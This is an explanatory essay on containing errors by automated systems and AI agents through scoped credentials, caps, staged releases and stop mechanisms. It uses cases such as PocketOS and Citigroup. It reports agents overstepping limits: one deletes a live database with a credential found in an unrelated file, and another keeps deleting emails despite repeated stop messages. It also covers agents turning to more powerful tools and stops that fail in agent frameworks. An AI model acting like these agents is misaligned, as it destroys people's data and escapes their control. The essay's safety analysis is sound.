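PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token, a stored key that lets software act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to send a single command that deleted PocketOS's live database within nine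 seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though this one fits what happened. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so it had exceeded its authority as PocketOS understood it. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that its programming interface (which lets software give Railway commands) treated the request like any other that carried a valid token.

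Crane and Railway disagree about what limits were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens confined to one workspace, project or environment, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice clear, and PocketOS ended up with one that covered its whole account. Both accept that the token could do far more than manage domains.

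A narrower token of the kind Railway describes might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token confined to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live volume. The limit Crane asked for, on the type of action, would have prevented the deletion wherever the token applied. An expiry date might also have helped, since the token was long-lived.

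Another limit existed but did not cover the route the agent took. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (August 2025) had announced that deleted volumes would remain recoverable for 48 hours. This 48-hour window applied to deletions made on the dashboard, the website where people manage their accounts, but deletions made through the programming interface still took effect immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access applies here because the agent could bypass the safeguard without defeating it.

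At first the backups appeared to be lost as well. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest copy he could restore was three months old and that Railway could not say whether it could recover anything more recent. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the Saturday helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Early news reports treated the loss as lasting. An article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) predicted weeks of reconstruction. It also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's post puts the deletion on Friday the 24th.

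Those reports were soon out of date, because Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Tom's Hardware's follow-up to its earlier story, described the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site.

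Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups themselves, citing the incident as the reason in its 1 May announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay limits the permanent damage one command can do, whatever token is used, but only if the customer notices within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed at once because its clients could not work, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for months.

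Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for AI agents, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user pick the projects an agent can reach. An agent can still do damage with a tool it is supposed to have, so his claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### Permissions that add up

Apart from the breadth of the token, none of the permissions in the PocketOS case looks reckless on its own. A coding agent has to read project files and run commands, and somebody has to manage the domains. But an agent that can do both can find a token in a file and use it. Together, these permissions let the agent delete the company's data, which nobody had meant to allow.

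An agent's reach can also extend through other agents. Suppose one agent sorts incoming invoices into a folder, and a second pays whatever is in the folder. The first has no access to the bank account, but if it files a fraudulent invoice, the second may pay it. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is therefore insufficient for agents, and proposes also counting the powers of every other agent that an agent can influence. He also describes a related problem in which an agent that cannot read confidential files can approve access for others.

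Parisel's method starts by drawing the organisation as a tree, with the company at the root, then divisions, departments and individual resources. It measures how far apart two resources are by the depth D of the smallest unit that contains both:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

F is a weight between 1 and 2 for how sensitive the resources are. With F at 1, the distance is 0.5 for resources in different divisions (D = 0) and 0.125 for resources in different departments of the same division (D = 1). Each further level divides the distance by four. Since F can at most double the result, a pair of permissions that spans two divisions always scores higher than a pair within one division.

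The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. The permissions involved must also span at least a distance chosen by the company. The arrows lead from the invoice-sorting agent to the paying agent, so the bank account counts towards the sorter's reach.

An arrow in the result means that a set of permissions might let one agent control another, not that it does. Parisel deliberately treats every message link as running both ways, which will flag some harmless pairs. The threshold and weights are also policy choices. The method is most useful for deciding where to look, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and nobody will check them all by hand.

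Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that least privilege also reduces interactions between privileged programs. Parisel's criticism applies mainly to the usual practice of reviewing permissions one at a time. For the invoice agents, the remedy may be an ordinary scope limit where they interact, such as letting the second agent pay only suppliers that a person has already registered.

### Why a cap on each action does not cap the total

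Limits on access determine which things a decision can affect, but not how much damage a permitted action can do when the agent repeats it. The shop's agent can refund up to $100 at a time, 20 times a minute. If a fault makes every refund wrong and the shop takes 30 minutes to stop the agent, the most it can lose is:

$100 × 20 × 30 = $60,000

The loss is 600 times the largest refund, even though both limits worked as intended. The loss also depends on how quickly somebody reacts. If the fault begins in the evening and nobody notices for eight hours, the same two limits allow a loss of $960,000.

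With a daily cap of $5,000, the agent reaches the limit after 50 refunds, or two and a half minutes, and the day's loss stays at $5,000 whether the shop reacts within 30 minutes or not until closing time. The cap resets at midnight, so a fault that goes unnoticed for a month could cost $150,000. A second cap of, say, $20,000 a month would limit that loss.

The shop has to keep one total across all copies of the agent. If it runs ten copies and each keeps its own count, the cap is really $50,000. The shop also needs to cap the total for each order, because an agent that can refund the same order five times can pay out $500 on it without breaking the $100 limit on each refund.

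Caps on spending do not protect a claimant whose benefits the office wrongly refuses. The office could cap the number of payments its program can stop in a day and send any further cases to staff. That would contain a fault that cut off thousands of families in a day. But when the program miscalculates the income of people paid every four weeks, it causes only 100 wrong refusals a day. If the normal number of refusals varies by more than that, any cap loose enough for ordinary work would let them all through. Caps can contain errors that are unusually large or numerous, but not a small, steady number that look like ordinary decisions.

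### Citigroup's mistaken basket trade

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system had one box for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

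Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes two kinds of limit in the order system. A hard block cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss.

The trader first checked a field that should have displayed the value of the basket. A price feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price, and the trader saw the expected 58 million with a minus sign. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A final window showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

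| What happened to the order | Value |
| --- | --- |
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | $248 billion |
| The next system rejected, because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during the sale | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but they applied to each stock separately. The value limit was $2 billion per stock, while the average order in the basket was $1.27 billion. Under that limit alone, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but London had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket.

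London did have a $100 million soft block on the total. It was triggered, but without the price data its message was only that the system could not find the basket's value. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), this message was at the bottom of the list of 711. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, the system would have held the order until it could calculate its size.

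The same desk had already had a smaller mishap in November 2020. Afterwards, a trader who had closed a warning pop-up indicated that traders often received it because of data problems. An internal audit that year found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. A warning that people can dismiss may still be useful if somebody reviews the dismissals, but here it relied on traders reading a message they were used to closing.

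Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion partly because the trader had chosen a method that spreads sales over the day. The method is meant to get a good price, but here it also worked as a rate limit. It gave the trader time to notice a strange figure in another system and cancel the order about 14 minutes after the sales began. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it £27,766,200 (FCA) and £33,880,000 (PRA), both after a 30% discount for settling.

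Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a hard block in London on baskets worth more than $4 billion and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The basket limit matters more, because 349 stocks at $250 million each would still total $87 billion. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A hard block has to be high enough to allow the largest legitimate trade, so smaller errors still trigger at most a warning.

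The PRA also describes a fault in May 2021 that a rate limit could have contained. Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock, and had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it, which would take about half an hour at that rate. A limit of ten orders a second would have allowed about 18,000 in the same time. Citigroup had a check for duplicate orders, but a software bug switched it off when technicians disabled another check they considered redundant.

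### What limits cost

A limit tight enough to reduce damage will sometimes stop work that should go ahead. If the shop recalls a faulty $90 kettle and 80 customers ask for their money on the same day, the $5,000 cap lets the agent pay 55 of them and leaves 25 waiting. If a fault causes 50 wrong refunds in the morning, they use up the cap, and customers owed refunds that afternoon have to wait too. The shop can reduce these delays by passing further requests to a person once the agent reaches the cap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent, and notes that the field has no agreed way of doing so.

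Stopping half of a transaction can be worse than stopping all of it. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first two million shares into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase drove up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but Citigroup's systems did not link the two orders.

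Trading desks routinely split orders to fit under a limit, and Citigroup later adapted its software to avoid breaching exchanges' limits. Other workarounds defeat the limit's purpose. For example, people who keep running into missing permissions may ask for one broad credential and store it somewhere convenient. Software agents may also look for workarounds. Yang and colleagues found that agents turned to more powerful tools after connection errors, and a refusal might have a similar effect, although they did not test it. Designers should therefore deny the agent access to more powerful tools rather than only rank them lower on its list.

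Permissions also tend to grow, because people ask for more when they lack something and rarely give up what they no longer use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. In another study it cites, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. According to the paper, excess authority persists because it mostly goes unused, which makes it easy to overlook until an agent uses it.

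An organisation can remove permissions that nobody has used for some months, though this risks removing some that are needed only at the end of the year or in an emergency. The UK's Cabinet Office advises keeping the permissions for security-critical tasks separate from those for daily work, and giving people a process for requesting changes. If the process is quick, people have less reason to keep access they don't need.

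Numerical limits drift in the same way. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders changed the maximum order value in one quoting system about 985 times without the approval that company policy required. According to the PRA, the traders did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but nobody had checked those.

Another limit at Citigroup suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% since the order. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken trade more than two years later. The 15% limit suspended eight of the trader's orders, and the FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more of them and reduced the amount sold. If the increase had come with an expiry date, somebody would have had to decide whether to renew it.

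## Trying a decision rule on a few cases first

The program that miscalculates four-weekly pay causes only 100 wrong refusals a day, too few for a cap to catch. The benefits office can still protect most claimants by letting a new program decide only a few claims at first, which engineers call a staged or canary release. If the program decides 2% of claims, it handles 200 a day and wrongly refuses about two. A fault that lasts 30 days then costs claimants $12,000 instead of $600,000.

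### Widening in steps

For the benefits office, a staged release could work like this:

1. Before the release, the office decides what it will measure, which results would count as failure and how it would go back to the old process.
2. It picks 2% of claims at random for the new program, while clerks decide the rest as before.
3. Staff check decisions from both groups and compare the errors.
4. If the program does at least as well as the clerks, it gets 10% of claims, then half, then all of them, with a pause and a new comparison at each step.
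5. If results worsen at any step, the clerks take back all the claims.

The random choice matters. If the office started with its simplest claims, the program would look better than it is.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, automates most of this for its software. As *Code Orange* (2026) explains, each team defines in advance what success and failure look like. New software handles employees' traffic first, then growing shares of customers, and the system automatically restores the old version if a measurement goes wrong.

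Companies vary widely in how long they pause between stages of a release. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that the web-hosting company Vercel releases changes to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, waiting six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with a single machine and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere. The payments company Stripe released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically withdrew 1,100 of them, but it never said how many of those withdrawals were false alarms.

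A fault in the trial can still harm people outside it if both groups share equipment. If the new program overloads the database that the clerks also use, all claims stop. To prevent this, Cloudflare runs separate copies of some services for separate groups of customers. One copy of the system that runs customers' own programs serves only customers on the free plan, and it gets changes first. The benefits office could split its claimants among ten installations, each with its own database, so that a fault in one would reach a tenth of them. The split would not protect against a faulty update that all ten receive at once.

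### How many cases to check

If a program gets a share p of its decisions wrong, each decision has a 1 − p chance of being right. When errors are independent, the chance that n decisions are all right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error among them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the benefits office, p is 0.01 and n is 200, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. That assumes staff check all 200 decisions and recognise any error they see. If they check only 50, the chance falls to 39%. Staff would need to check far more cases to have the same chance of finding a rarer fault.

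| Share of decisions the fault affects | Chance that a day's 200 cases include one | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Days at 200 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 299 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 2,995 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 29,956 | 150 |

One error may be enough reason to reject the program if staff can trace it to a cause that will affect other people too, such as the formula for four-weekly pay. Otherwise it is weak evidence against the program, because clerks also make mistakes. Suppose the clerks get 1% of decisions wrong and the program gets 2% wrong. In 200 decisions each, the office would expect two errors from the clerks and four from the program, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the office would have to check about 2,300 decisions from each, which would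 take nearly 12 days.

### What a small trial misses

The last row of the table describes a fault that affects one claimant in 10,000, perhaps people with a rare combination of pension and part-time work. At full scale it would wrongly refuse one person every day, but a two-week trial on 2% of claims would probably not include any affected claimants. The office can improve its chances of finding the fault by adding unusual claims to the trial, if it can guess which kinds of claim are likely to cause trouble.

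Some harm appears only after the trial has ended. Paddo recounts how Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code in 2026 to three changes, including a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write less that made its code worse. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. Anthropic promised gradual releases and longer trial periods, but paddo points out that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours doesn't help if the complaints arrive three weeks later. A benefits office could run its trial for months, but most claimants would have to wait that long for any improvement.

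Errors that checkers don't recognise are harder to deal with. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people corrected only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. If the office's checkers did no better, their chance of spotting an error in the first 200 decisions would drop from 87% to 46%. Checking a larger sample can make up for this, unless the checkers miss every error of a given kind.

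In a shadow run, the new program processes the same claims as the clerks, and staff look into the disagreements. Nobody acts on the program's answers, so the run puts no claimant at risk. The program and the clerks would disagree about many people with four-weekly pay, so staff could find the fault without knowing what to look for. But a shadow run can't reveal mistakes that the program and the clerks both make, or how a wrong refusal affects someone's life.

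### Changes that skipped the stages

Four large outages between July 2024 and December 2025 had a similar cause. In each case, the company already released its software in stages but released the software's data or settings all at once.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released new versions of its Falcon security software to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The files Falcon used to detect new threats did not go through these stages.

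CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file had 21 fields, but its Falcon software supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every test, and every file released in March and April 2024, accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July a new file required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file did not repair them, and it took ten days for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

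A small first stage easily catches this kind of fault, since a crashed computer is hard to miss. CrowdStrike promised to send each new file to successively larger groups, with time in between to measure its effects, and to let customers decide when and where to install it.

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 is a harder case, because the faulty code had gone through a staged release. According to Google's incident report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the code checked customers' usage limits and reached one region after another from 29 May. The faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet, so nothing went wrong at first. Two weeks later Google added a policy with blank fields, which its databases copied around the world within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. Engineers had a switch to turn the code off,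 and regions began to recover within 40 minutes, but the largest took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Google promised to spread such data gradually and to put every change to critical software behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for one group at a time. It also wrote that a flag would have exposed this fault in staging. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions how Google could know this, since the fault had stayed hidden for two weeks in live use. A flag limits who gets the code, but a trial can only reveal the fault if it includes the input that triggers it. Spreading the policy data gradually looks like the more useful promise.

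Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, according to Cloudflare (2025). The software that handles web traffic crashed because the file was too big for it. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, but a query rebuilt the file every five minutes and the system sent each new copy to the whole network. Only some copies came from updated parts of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Core traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input and to add more switches for turning features off.

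Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage. Engineers were gradually releasing a security change when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They turned the tool off using a system that reaches every server within seconds, which triggered a years-old bug. For about 25 minutes, the outage affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had already planned to release settings in stages but had not finished the work.

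Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had good reason to send these updates quickly, because attackers don't wait for a staged release. But Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested a new program for months and then changed the income limits for every claimant overnight.

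### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had a harder task than the companies, which could measure failure by counting crashes and error pages. It was testing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and city figures indicated that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real errors in a larger share of them, and spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

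Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, to give each welfare application a risk score. Amsterdam first ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was almost twice as likely to flag people wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. Most of this gap disappeared after the city adjusted the weight of cases in the training data. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a Dutch public register, predicted that Smart Check would choose cases better than staff and treat most groups more equally.

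The live trial took place in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that Dutch nationals were now more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

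Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 200 people and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 18% of the time even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

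The design also made the results harder to interpret. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article says a person also reviewed each application. Both could be partly right, because the register describes an employee checking the applications that the model flagged. But a check by someone who knows about the flag doesn't provide an independent comparison. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have provided one.

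Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, said the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a trial that showed such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The city then went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

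The trial limited the damage. Tests on old applications had made the model look fair, but the city discovered the problem after 1,600 live applications. By contrast, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which also involved a fraud-detection algorithm, nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused over six years.

### Who bears the risk

The people in a trial bear a risk for the benefit of everyone who comes later. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to Smart Check in March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Unlike Cloudflare's free customers, who also get changes first, welfare applicants can't switch to another provider.

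Supporters of trials reply that releasing a rule to everyone at once exposes more people to the same risk, and that the old process harms people too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that any solution will take trial and error and somebody has to bear the consequences of the errors. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

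This is a good argument for a trial over a full release, but the Council thought the city should not score applicants at all, and a trial cannot settle that disagreement. Officials also can't safely assume that applicants would agree to take part. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers pay them to guess accurately. The possibility of an appeal raised trust only slightly.

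A city that goes ahead anyway can reduce the burden on applicants. It can complete a shadow run first and choose participants at random, so that the burden doesn't fall on whichever group is easiest to experiment on. It can also keep paying people while it investigates them, and promise in advance to correct any wrong decision without waiting for the applicant to complain.

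## Stopping a system that keeps deciding wrongly

A fault that gets through the trial will keep producing wrong decisions until somebody stops it. The size of the loss depends on how fast it grows and how long the stop takes:

loss before the stop = loss per minute × delay in minutes

The fault in four-weekly pay costs the benefits office's claimants $20,000 a day, or about $14 a minute. An hour's delay in stopping the system hardly matters, but a month's delay does. A trading firm can lose $10 million a minute, so it has no time to hold a meeting before stopping its system.

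### How much to stop

An operator can interrupt a single action, suspend a class of decisions, or switch off the whole system. For example, a programmer might cancel one command while the agent carries on with other work. The benefits office could stop its program from refusing people who are paid every four weeks and let it decide everyone else's claims. A person can order any of these stops, or the system can halt automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold.

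A narrow stop leaves unaffected cases alone, but the operator must be able to tell which cases are affected. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The benefits office would have the same problem if its records didn't show how often each claimant gets paid.

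Stopping a system involves more than switching it off. If the office's checkers find an unusual number of wrong refusals, they have to tell someone who can act without the director's permission, such as a duty manager. The manager suspends the program's refusals. Staff then deal with unfinished work, such as refusal letters waiting in the print queue and payments due to end at midnight, while clerks take over new claims. The program resumes only after someone has fixed the fault and tested the fix.

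Giving people the authority to stop a system does not guarantee that they will use it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes, and he died ten days later. Perez describes how riders passed him without pressing the stop button, which anyone may press.

Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, roughly 80% were classified as cases where nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, in most cases of economic harm nobody had the legal or institutional power to order it, while in most incidents with AI agents the technical means were missing. The 80% probably overstates how rare stops are, because a fault that somebody halts within minutes is less likely to be reported.

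### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

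SMARS still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if turned on. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once turned it on.

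Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician left out one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing in stages did not expose the omission, presumably because customer orders that used the new setting did not begin until 1 August. Seven servers then handled the orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg.

The first warnings came before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

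Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average rate the account would have passed its limit in under a second. An automatic halt tied to that limit could have stopped SMARS almost immediately.

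Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then set off Power Peg on those servers as well. Disconnecting SMARS first would have stopped the trading even if no one knew what was wrong.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into four million trades. The average loss was:

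$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss might well have been lower, since the failed fix made matters worse later. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, 2.6% of what the fault had already cost it.

### Choosing a threshold

Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered when losses passed a limit. A trading firm can measure its losses as they happen, but the benefits office learns of wrong decisions only when somebody checks them, so it has to base its threshold on a sample of decisions.

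Suppose the office checks 200 of its 10,000 decisions each day, chosen at random, and normally 1% are wrong. The checkers will find two errors on an average day, but sometimes none and sometimes five. The Poisson distribution gives the approximate probability of finding exactly k errors when the average is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The office will halt the program if checkers find seven or more errors in a day. With λ = 2, the probability of six or fewer errors is 99.55%, so the office will have a false alarm on about 0.45% of days. If the error rate rises to 5%, λ becomes 10, and there is about an 87% chance that the office will halt the program on the first day.

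A lower threshold catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms. The choice of threshold matters most for small faults. For example, if the four-weekly pay fault added to the usual 1% error rate, it would raise the rate only to 2%.

| Errors that trigger a halt | False alarms at the normal 1% | Chance of a halt on the first day at 5% | Average wait for a halt at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
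| 5 or more | One day in 19 | 97% | 2.7 days |
| 7 or more | One day in 220 | 87% | 9 days |
| 10 or more | One day in 21,500 | 54% | 123 days |

At 2%, waiting nine days would cost claimants $180,000, and waiting 123 days would cost them about $2.5 million. Halting at five errors would reduce the loss to $54,000, but the office would stop its program needlessly about 19 times a year. Managers might then start overriding the halt, much as Citigroup's traders clicked through warnings they were used to seeing.

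A weekly count works better for small, steady faults. In a week's 1,400 checked decisions, the office expects 14 errors at the normal rate and 28 if the rate doubles. Halting at 25 errors would cause a false alarm in about one week in 200 and catch a doubled rate in its first full week 74% of the time. The office could run both counts, using the daily one for sudden failures. It could also alert a manager at five errors in a day and halt the system automatically only at seven.

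These figures assume that errors occur independently. A batch of unusual claims could push the count over the threshold even if the program hasn't changed. Checkers should also look at what the errors have in common. Two wrong refusals in one day are normal, but if both involve claimants paid every four weeks, the case for suspending refusals for that group is stronger than the case for halting everything.

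### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. The agent was running on a Mac mini and taking her instructions through a chat app.

In posts reproduced by Willison, Yue explained that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent therefore exceeded its authority, but she would have needed the same kind of stop if she had allowed it to delete emails and it had chosen badly.

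At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear out old messages, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Both of her messages probably failed because the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the version that came out just afterwards added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. Even in that version a stop phrase had to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still not have worked. "Stop" on its own probably would have worked all along, but few people in an emergency know which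 phrases are accepted.

The software should err towards stopping. If any message containing "stop" halted the agent, a user who asked about a bus stop would interrupt it, but could then tell it to continue. Strict matching prevents these false alarms but can miss a real request to stop, which is how Yue lost hundreds of emails. A separate stop button would avoid the problem of wording, provided it acts on the program directly and doesn't send the model a message.

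Leaving the model to interpret an interruption is risky even if the message reaches it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong models on web tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through, and found that the agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. According to *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, an interrupted agent should stop making changes, hold or cancel pending operations, save its place, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume.

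By September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), users on some connections could correct ongoing work while the model was still responding. The same version could resume some interrupted tasks after a restart. That is useful after a power cut, but a user who restarts a computer to stop a runaway task needs to be sure the task won't start again.

### Actions still under way

Some of an agent's work can continue after it accepts a stop command. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agents and found that none fully enforced its own stops. In some, a tool that was already running could still change something after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. A user might see that a run was cancelled and later find that it had still sent an email.

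Pauses for approval had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five, a parallel action could take effect during the pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap caused no harm. However, malicious instructions could reliably trigger the problem.

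Khan's remedy is to pass every action through a gate outside the framework before it takes effect. After a stop, the gate rejects any further action by the agent. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Like any scope limit, it works only if the agent has no way around it, and it can't recall an email already sent.

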